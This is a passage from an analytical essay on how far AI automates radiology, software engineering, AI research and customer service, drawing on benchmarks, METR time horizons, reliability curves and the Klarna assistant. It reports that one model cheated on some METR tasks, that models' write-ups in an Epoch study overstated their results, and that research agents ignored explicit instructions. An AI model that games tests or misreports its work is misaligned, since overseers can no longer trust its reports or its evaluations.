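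General models seem to transfer better to new hospitals. RADAR's average AUC was about 0.895 at eight outside centers, only slightly below its score where it was developed, although each center tested only 68 to 136 of the conditions. *Astra CTRG*, another 2026 model, drafts CT reports. At outside hospitals, without training on local data, it helped junior and mid-level radiologists draft chest reports 29.6 percent faster.

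A model can perform well on average and still have a serious weakness. In *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested RADAR on scans of liver tumors from hospitals it had never encountered, asking it to identify each tumor's type. Some were cancers, and others were hemangiomas, which are harmless growths of blood vessels. They also trained a simple classifier on RADAR's internal features, without changing the model itself.

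| Patients | Version | Type correct | Cancers called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, 517 patients | RADAR as released | 54.4% | 129 of 421 |
| First hospital, 517 patients | Classifier trained on this hospital's cases | 79.9% | 5 of 421 |
| Second hospital, 82 scans | RADAR as released | 72.0% | 8 of 47 |
| Second hospital, 82 scans | Classifier from the first hospital | 65.9% | 0 of 47 |
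| Second hospital, 82 scans | Same classifier, adjusted to local cases | 76.8% | 6 of 47 |

RADAR scores each condition separately for whether it is present, and its developers did not train it to choose between conditions. The improvement at the first hospital shows that its features already held much of the information needed to choose. This failure is encouraging because a few hundred local cases were enough to fix most of it.

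The repair did not fully transfer to the second hospital, where the borrowed classifier misclassified 14 of 35 harmless growths as cancer. Local adjustment improved its accuracy, but it then classified six cancers as harmless. With only 82 scans, chance could explain the differences in accuracy. Still, a hospital that installed such a model would have to decide which type of error was worse and check the results on its own patients, much as Waymo validates its system again in each new area.

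### What general models score on hard cases

Chatbots that accept images are not limited to one kind of scan, so researchers have tested them on difficult scans of many kinds. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) built *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* from 50 cases that two radiologists chose as hard but solvable from the image alone. Board-certified radiologists scored 83 percent, trainees 45 percent and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent.

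That gap narrowed quickly. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, published on November 20, 2025, the team reported that Google's new model scored 51 percent through its web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs with more reasoning.

A second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and scores confidence as well as accuracy. Confident correct answers earn full marks, confident wrong answers lose the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the strongest of 16 models came close to the radiologists on plain accuracy. On the confidence-weighted score, the radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to get about 75 percent right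 to match the radiologists, and 69 percent to match Fable.

This overconfidence limits automation more than the errors do. A hospital could let a model handle half its scans alone if the model could reliably identify which half it reads correctly. Koopman thought the same requirement was especially hard for robotaxis, which must ask for help when they need it. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues found the same problem in written medical questions, where even very accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain.

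Another October 2026 paper, *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan), tested seven systems on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopedics, each with a feature that experts expected to mislead a program relying on familiar patterns. The systems gave acceptable answers in 47 of 224 attempts, or 21 percent. Because the cases were chosen to mislead the systems, the results can't show how often the systems fail on ordinary patients. One author works for a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the unreleased cases.

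All seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases. If each had failed independently 79 percent of the time, we would expect about six such cases. Some of the excess must come from cases that are harder for everyone, including doctors. But in nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems also chose the same wrong answer. A hospital that uses a second company's model to check the first may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

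Published tests may also overstate the models' ability. The company Mercor wrote 200 new questions to extend a public test of medical image reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5 percent on the old questions and 64.7 percent on the new ones, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell by about 21 points. Either the new questions are harder or some of the old ones were in the models' training data.

### The Microsoft diagnosis study

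When a diagnosis depends on reasoning from written findings, AI does much better. Microsoft tested its diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, against experienced physicians on simulated patients based on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both the system and the physicians asked questions and ordered tests step by step before settling on a diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that the system solved up to 85 percent of the cases, more than four times the physicians' rate.

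The stepwise design is much harder than a multiple-choice exam, which supplies all the relevant facts at once. A language model held the record of each case and released a finding only when asked for it, so a doctor who never thought of ordering a liver biopsy never learned its result. The physicians had to work without reference materials, so the comparison probably overstates the AI's lead over a doctor who can look things up.

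A model trained on the medical literature should have its biggest advantage on rare diseases. Suppose one person in 100,000 develops a certain disease each year. A family doctor with 2,000 patients would see a new case about once in 50 years, which is longer than most careers. In a country of 330 million, doctors would diagnose about 3,300 cases a year and publish reports on some of them. Under the power-law model with *s* = 2, pooling the experience of 1,000 doctors makes the unseen share about 32 times smaller than one doctor's.

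The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised the question of whether Microsoft's system, tested on 304 cases from a medical journal, was good only at diagnosing rare diseases. The study can't answer this, because the journal mostly publishes unusual or puzzling cases. The argument about experience predicts that the AI's lead over doctors would shrink on ordinary patients.

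The comparison favored the system in two ways. The physicians were generalists working alone, while a real hospital would send many of these patients to a specialist who had seen the disease before. The system also received scan results as written findings, so it did not have to interpret images.

*ABRA* (2026) tested AI agents that operate radiology software. Ten models marked up scans correctly 69 to 100 percent of the time when the researchers supplied the correct findings, but only 0 to 25 percent of the time when the models had to read the scans themselves. A model that has read enough text can learn rare facts, but examples of rare appearances on scans are harder to collect. Xiao Wenbo, the radiology chief at the Hangzhou hospital, told 新智元 that one disease can look different in different patients, and different diseases can look the same.

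### Rare facts and unusual circumstances

An ordinary disease can also be hard to diagnose when the patient's situation is unusual. A patient may say "no medicines" but mean no prescription medicines. Records from the last hospital may be missing, or a clerk may have attached someone else's scan. A daughter interpreting for her mother may leave out her mother's drinking.

Of these two kinds of difficulty, rare facts are easier for AI to learn. The symptoms of an obscure enzyme disorder, for example, are the same in every country, and once somebody publishes them, every model can learn them. Unusual circumstances are mostly combinations of ordinary things, like Koopman's pedestrian with a hand on a stop sign, and few people write them down. A published case usually leaves out the false leads, because by then the author knows the diagnosis and which facts mattered. In driving, an unfamiliar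 road sign is a rare fact, and the police traffic break on Interstate 280 was an unusual circumstance.

The Microsoft study mainly tests rare facts. Its simulated patients are drawn from complete records, so they do not forget an operation or hide an addiction. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing circumstances by pairing one set of images with a history that deliberately contradicted it. Only a system that reported what the images showed could pass. Trusting a misleading history over correct imaging is one of the 18 recurring failures they list. They also posed six cases as both multiple-choice and open questions, and 16 of 42 verdicts changed with the format, although the patient and images were identical.

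Misleading histories also fool doctors, so a fair test would include both doctors and the AI. Researchers could delete one record from each simulated case, or add one false statement, and measure how much accuracy falls for the AI and for physicians. If the AI's accuracy fell much further, the 85 percent would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a busy clinic. Doctors also have other ways to recover from a bad history, such as examining the patient, phoning a relative or noticing that someone looks much sicker than their chart suggests. An AI can use these only if someone else gathers the information.

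### Results with real patients

The best recent evidence from real care comes from China, where a DAMO Academy program looks for pancreatic cancer on ordinary CT scans taken for other reasons. Radiologists can hardly see the disease on these scans. By early August 2026, the program had analyzed more than 240,000 scans at a hospital in Ningbo and found 84 cancers, 43 of them early (夏, 2026, *AI医生的“全科时代”来了*). Surgeons operated on 38 of the patients to try to cure them.

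In validation, the program caught 92.9 percent of pancreatic cancers and correctly cleared 99.9 percent of people without one. At those rates, a program that found 84 cancers in 240,000 scans would miss about six and raise about 240 false alarms, so nearly three in four alarms would be wrong. When a disease is rare, doctors still have to check the alarms from even a very accurate tool, but checking a few hundred people to find 84 cancers is well worth the effort.

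夏 also describes a clinical trial in Shanghai, in which 90 percent of the pancreatic cancer patients in the screened group were alive after a year, against 49 percent in the control group. Those figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because survival is normally measured from diagnosis. Finding a cancer a year sooner therefore adds a year of survival even if the patient dies on the same day they would have without screening. Comparing deaths from pancreatic cancer among everyone in each group would avoid this problem. In another deployment, a liver model read the scans of more than 10,000 patients in two months and helped doctors find 15 metastases they had overlooked, at most about one for every 700 patients.

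In all of these projects, the AI adds a second look to a doctor's work, often at something the doctor would not have found. None of them tests the AI reading alone, which is what Hinton's forecast was about.

### Who signs the report

US payment rules would keep doctors in charge even if the technical problems were solved. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software read its normal chest X-rays alone would lose those payments, so it has little reason to try.

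Liability also discourages automation. When a radiologist misses a tumor, the patient can sue the radiologist, but it is unclear who would be liable for software working alone. If its maker were liable, it would face a correlated risk that no single doctor does. One faulty update could cause the software to miss the same kind of tumor in hundreds of hospitals before anyone noticed, leading to many lawsuits at once.

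That radiologists still have jobs is therefore weak evidence about the long tail, as is the absence of rural robotaxis. A change in the payment rule would be more informative. If Medicare agreed to pay for AI to read one common type of scan unsupervised and hospitals still kept a doctor on every case, technical failures or liability would be a more likely obstacle than payment.

The rules also assume that the doctor's final read is a real check, which may become less true with time. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4 percent, down from 28.4 percent. Xiao similarly worries about young radiologists, whose reports approach senior quality with AI and drop back without it. Xiao wants doctors to read each scan themselves before the AI checks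 it, then look into every disagreement. That should protect their skill, but it would give up much of the time the AI saves.

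## Software engineering and AI research

Software engineers can usually find an error and undo it before it does any harm. A programmer can run a change against hundreds of automatic tests within minutes, ask a colleague to read it, and go back to the previous version if it still causes trouble. If Christiano is right that work is easier to automate than driving when its results can be checked, AI should be doing a larger share of this job on its own than of a driver's or a radiologist's.

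Software also has a better public measure of progress than either of those jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete, and calls this the model's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. For most tasks, it pays professionals to do the work as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it run programs and work through many steps, attempts each task six times. METR plots the agent's success rate against the human time and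 fits a falling curve:

S(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the time at which success reaches 50 percent (the 50 percent horizon), and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter time at which the curve crosses 80 percent. Both horizons measure human time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The professionals are also new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who knows the project.

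Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes with 50 percent success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and found faster doubling, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls guessing in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

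METR added much longer tasks for its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons and doubled at nearly the same pace. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent means roughly seven to ten hours at 80 percent.

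The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. A consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

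However, each doubling of the time horizon may not reflect the same improvement in AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Ord's half-life model

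An agent fails about half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon, so anyone relying on one needs to know the length of task it can complete 99 percent of the time. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 228 tasks would show only that the failure rate was below about 1.3 percent.

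The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to calculate it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Success then falls by a constant factor for each unit of task length, in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

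Solving for the length gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*). With a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR thought its 228 tasks could measure reliably, the length for 99 percent success is about 14 minutes (960 minutes × log₂(1/0.99), or 960 × 0.0145). A 16-hour task contains 69 stretches of 14 minutes, and 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5, which matches the 50 percent success rate at the horizon. For 99.9 percent success, the length drops to about 83 seconds. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, each further nine of reliability at a given task length takes about a year.

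METR's measurements fit this model only roughly. The model implies that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. Agents are therefore less reliable on short tasks than the half-life suggests. The people METR timed did better on long tasks than a half-life predicts. About half succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 percent succeeded at twelve-hour tasks, where a half-life of an hour and a half predicts about 0.4 percent.

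Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which adds one number, *k*, to Ord's:

*p*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's model, in which the risk of failure per minute is constant. When *k* is below 1, that risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant rate.

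The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. The table shows the results of all three for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours.

| Curve | 80% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's half-life | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's curve, with an 80% horizon one fifth as long | 3.2 hours | 75 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 50 seconds |

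Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted METR's data better for seven models and METR's own curve fitted better for seven others, so the data don't show which is better. The human results are a reason to distrust all of these curves at high success rates. For people, a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.37 and a 50 percent horizon of an hour and a half implies 99 percent success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second, which is absurd. Ord concludes that 99 percent horizons are deeply uncertain.

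### Agents that correct their mistakes

In Ord's first model, any failed step ends the attempt. But an agent writing software can run a test and, if it fails, fix the fault. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and noticed that newer AI models adapted to their mistakes much more often, while older ones repeated the action that had failed.

Correcting errors at a steady rate lengthens the half-life but is still consistent with the half-life model. An agent that gets 2 percent of steps wrong and repairs nine in ten of those errors has the same half-life as an agent that gets 0.2 percent wrong and repairs none. The model stops holding when the chance of repair depends on the stage of the work. An agent that runs every test at the end gets a second chance at all its earlier steps, so it is less likely to fail a long task than its error rate per step would suggest. Hamilton suspects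 that people have a lower *k* because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

The risk of failure can also appear to fall without any correction. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 100 hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour. The average success rate is 47 percent at 10 hours and still 44 percent at 20 hours, where a single half-life would give 22 percent, because nearly all the successes by 10 hours come from the tasks with the longer half-life. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can always produce a curve like METR's if the curve is shallow enough, so such a curve cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

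METR's results suggest that much of the effect comes from mixing tasks the model reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which were close to its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts at about a third and failed on all six at another third. If each attempt had been a coin flip, all six would have had the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks.

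Zhao also tested two open models on puzzles whose steps a program could check one by one. When the models had to complete twice as many steps, they did worse even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. A half-life can't describe this, because it implies that a model is as likely to fail in the first hour of a long task as in a one-hour task.

### What checking and undoing are worth

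How reliable an agent needs to be depends on what happens to its mistakes. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes to a program and gets 20 wrong. Automatic tests stop 18 of the 20, and a colleague who reviews the remaining 82 changes catches one of the last two. The team accepts one faulty change out of the original hundred instead of 20, so the checks add more than one nine of reliability. People still stay busy, because the reviewer has to read 82 changes to find one fault.

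Version control, software that records every change to a program, limits the harm from the faults that remain by letting a team return to any earlier version. If a bad release harms customers at a steady rate, undoing it after ten minutes instead of ten days cuts the harm by a factor of 1,440, about as much as three more nines of reliability would. Teams can cut it further by releasing a change to a few customers first. A taxi company cannot undo a collision, although it can stop the same fault from recurring across its fleet.

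But tests miss some kinds of fault. In one comparison, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a standard collection of programming problems. The reasons were poor code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Faults like these rarely hurt customers at once, but they make a program harder to change, which causes problems months later.

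An agent can also pass a test without doing the job. METR could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a reliable horizon in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A company that relies on tests alone would be closest to the last case, because it would accept whatever passed.

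Security flaws often get past tests too, and version control doesn't help much with them. Restoring last week's code takes a minute, but it doesn't retrieve a customer list that somebody has already copied.

Live systems have the same problem. An agent with access to a working database can delete records or send payments faster than anybody could review them, and version control can restore old code but not bank balances. In Ord's model, the 16-hour agent would fail between three and four times a year if it did one 14-minute job a day on such a system. Much like the robotaxi companies, teams usually restrict the domain by letting the agent work on a copy, or they make it ask a person before any step they can't reverse.

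### How much of the work AI does

Decrypt reported that by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a new model, found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

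These findings are compatible because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If coding takes up 40 percent of the week and AI reduces that time to zero, the engineer works at most 1.7 times as fast. If supervising the AI then takes up 20 percent of the old week, that figure falls to 1.25.

The 88 percent is probably not a failure rate. "Steer or contribute" could mean rewriting half of a change or adding one sentence of guidance, and a cautious company may require a person even where the AI would have been right. Safety drivers on the Iowa shuttle also took over more often than they needed to. The number would be more informative if Google DeepMind published it every quarter, separately for small repairs and large projects.

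Other evidence suggests a bigger effect. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). METR examined Anthropic in October and concluded that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). AI probably accounts for most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But outsiders can't check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

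*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a small pilot that avoids that problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The task suits AI well because timing the program immediately shows whether each attempt has worked.

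Agents do much worse on work inside companies than METR's horizons would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At 80 percent success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had warned of a gap because its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and need no knowledge of a company's history. The projections come from a general index of AI ability, so some of the gap may be an error in converting that index into horizons.

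Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Research without an answer key

Research is a harder test than programming, because often no program can check whether an idea was worth pursuing. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of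 the method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the papers' original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. According to the team's own account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents gave up their ambitious targets within a day, never changed their approach and ignored explicit instructions. Two papers are a very small sample, and a grader who has spent months on a question may be hard to please, though that wouldn't explain why the agents ignored instructions.

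Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) found nearly the opposite. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that pace they would have matched the best experts less than four months earlier.

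The studies may disagree partly because Kirgis and colleagues published in July, a full doubling earlier at TasteVal's pace. But the studies also test different skills. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research judgment, uses "tactical taste" to mean deciding how to pursue a research question, including designing experiments and interpreting results, as distinct from choosing the question. TasteVal measured how few resources the model needed to answer questions that people had already chosen. Epoch's models had to come up with the idea itself, and Kirgis's agents had to decide how much to attempt and when to abandon an approach.

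Judgments about which project is worth doing are harder to score because experts disagree. Anthropic's TASTE test uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to measure how often a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. At first, the researchers agreed with each other barely more often than chance. Discussing the ratings and dropping those the raters doubted raised agreement to 68 percent. Anthropic separately estimates that researchers agree with the finished test's answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent at best, compared with 50 for guessing. With 92 pairs, chance could move that score by ten points either way, so it shows a weak ability at most.

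### A tail of odd cases or a missing skill

People still steer most of Google DeepMind's code changes, perhaps for one of two reasons. The AI may handle nearly all the work but fail on a long tail of odd cases, such as a forgotten dependency between two programs or an unwritten rule about one customer. Or it may lack a skill that every project needs, such as deciding what is worth building.

The METR update of November 2026 suggests that, at least in research, automation stalls because models lack a skill, not because they run into rare cases. Models from the same generation that finishes a week of checkable work also tried to design new AI evaluations for METR. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*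 (2026). If rare cases were the problem, most of the designs would have been useful and a few would have failed strangely. Deciding what to measure is a common case, since every project starts with it, as turning into fast traffic was for the Iowa shuttle.

Earlier models had a similar weakness. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. In November, METR (2026) rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

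Training methods offer an explanation. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives a reward for success, works best when a computer can score each attempt. This method has driven the gains in programming and mathematics. A choice of research direction may take a year to prove right, and by then many other things have changed, so experience alone would give the model no clear signal and add little. TasteVal is the best reason to doubt that this barrier is permanent. The part of judgment that saves computing power can be scored within hours or days, and models have been improving at it about as fast as METR's time horizons have grown.

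In ordinary programming the long tail probably matters more. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information, and every large company's software has its own undocumented history. Once someone documents a quirk, every copy of the agent can read about it, much as with Waymo's maps. A company should therefore be able to shrink this kind of tail by writing things down, even if the models stop improving.

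A laboratory could distinguish a long tail from a missing skill by logging why a person steps in each time. With a long tail, many reasons would appear only once, and the Good-Turing method would estimate the chance that the next one is new. With a missing skill, a few reasons would account for most of the log. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, could serve the same purpose. A long tail would leave most tasks at 4, almost automated, while a missing skill would leave a few near 0 and the rest at 5.

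A flat number also means different things depending on whether a long tail or a missing skill is holding automation back. A long tail wears away gradually, so if Google DeepMind's 88 percent barely moved for three years while its AI handled far more changes, that would point to a stall. If a skill is missing, the number could stay flat for just as long and then fall within months once a new model learned to do the part that people were doing.

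## Customer service and freelance projects

Common cases make up more of customer service than of freelance work. A lender's support desk answers the same few questions thousands of times a day, such as when a payment is due or where a refund has gone. A freelancer may make a 3D model of a ring one week and animate an advertisement for a tree-care firm the next. If variety holds automation back, AI should be doing far more of the support desk's work than of the freelancer's.

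### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, according to OpenAI. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent. Fortune (2024) reported that the results had changed Klarna's hiring in ways that disadvantaged non-engineers.

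If each agent works 160 hours a month, the comparison with 700 agents implies that each would handle about 20 of the 2.3 million conversations an hour, which is three minutes of staff time per conversation. This is much less than 11 minutes, possibly because agents often handle several chats at once. The assistant may also have taken mostly quick questions.

Complaints followed. The analyst Kate Leggett told Customer Experience Dive that customers got generic answers and that the assistant could not deal with more complicated questions. She also thought Klarna had let go of staff who knew the business well. In mid-2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said people would provide a "VIP" service while AI handled the easy questions, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Sacra also cites reports that Klarna was recruiting agents from its own customers, who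 would log in when demand rose.

Klarna kept the assistant, though. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Sacra gives about the same number of agents for early 2026. The rise from 700 to 853 is 22 percent, but the assistant may not have been handling a larger share of the questions, because the total number of chats may have grown too. Klarna seems to have settled on having AI answer common questions and people take the rest.

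### What an escalation costs

Customer service companies call it an escalation when the AI passes a conversation to a person. If the AI costs *a* per conversation, a human agent costs *h*, and the AI escalates a share *e* of conversations, the average cost per conversation is *a* + *eh*. Trying the AI first saves money whenever *a* is less than (1 − *e*)*h*.

If the AI costs 20 cents per conversation, a human agent costs $3.60 and the AI escalates 34 percent of conversations, the average cost is $0.20 + 0.34 × $3.60, or $1.42, which is 60 percent less than using only human agents. Even if the AI escalated 90 percent of conversations, it would pay for itself, since it would cost 20 cents per conversation and save an average of 36 cents in agent costs.

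This calculation assumes that escalated conversations take as long as the others, which is unlikely because the AI finishes more of the easy ones. Suppose that 80 of every 100 conversations are easy and take an agent four minutes each, and the other 20 are hard and take 20 minutes each. Suppose also that the AI finishes 80 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones.

| | Conversations | Finished by AI | Left for staff | Staff minutes before | Staff minutes after |
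|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 64 | 16 | 320 | 64 |
| Hard | 20 | 2 | 18 | 400 | 360 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 34 | 720 | 424 |

The AI finishes two thirds of the conversations, about the share that Klarna's assistant handled, but staff time falls by only 41 percent because the conversations that reach a person now average 12.5 minutes instead of 7.2. With staff time at 50 cents a minute, the cost is $2.32 per conversation, and the saving is 36 percent instead of 60. A manager who cut staff by two thirds to match the AI's share would leave the remaining agents with far more work than they could do.

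The same sorting makes satisfaction scores hard to compare. Suppose that 90 percent of customers with easy questions and 60 percent of those with hard ones end up satisfied, whether the AI or a person answers. The AI would then satisfy 89 percent of its customers and the staff only 74 percent of theirs, even though both do equally well on each kind of question. Klarna reported in late 2025 that satisfaction with its assistant was on par with satisfaction with human agents. If the human agents were getting harder questions, equal scores could mean that the assistant did worse on questions of the same difficulty.

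A low escalation rate can also hide failures. A company can reduce escalations by making it hard to reach a person, and an AI that gives a confident wrong answer doesn't escalate at all. If 2 percent of conversations end in an unnoticed mistake that costs $50 to fix, mistakes add $1 per conversation, which would cancel most of the $1.28 saved in the example. The drop in repeat inquiries at Klarna is therefore better evidence than the assistant's share of chats, since customers who get wrong answers tend to come back, although some give up.

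It is still much easier for a chatbot to hand a conversation to a human agent than for a robotaxi to hand over control of the car. A ten-minute wait for an agent annoys the customer, but a robotaxi waiting for remote assistance can block a lane of traffic. The agent can also read the chat, which contains most of the relevant facts.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom seen but which were common enough in the AI's training data for it to learn from. Agents already knew how to solve the most common problems, and the AI had little training data on the rarest ones. The tool dates from the GPT-3 era and only advised people,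 so the study doesn't show how many conversations a current model could finish alone. It does suggest that an AI trained on past conversations helps least with the rarest problems.

### Getting it right every time

A customer service AI gets the same request many times and has to handle it correctly each time. If it has a chance *p* of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding on all *k* attempts is *p*ᵏ. When *p* is 90 percent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 43 percent. Researchers call this measure pass^*k* and average it over all the tasks in a test.

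Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k* in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk. One language model plays the customer, and the AI under test has to follow a written policy while it looks up orders, issues refunds or changes bookings. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 60 percent of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but fewer than 25 percent of them in all eight of eight attempts.

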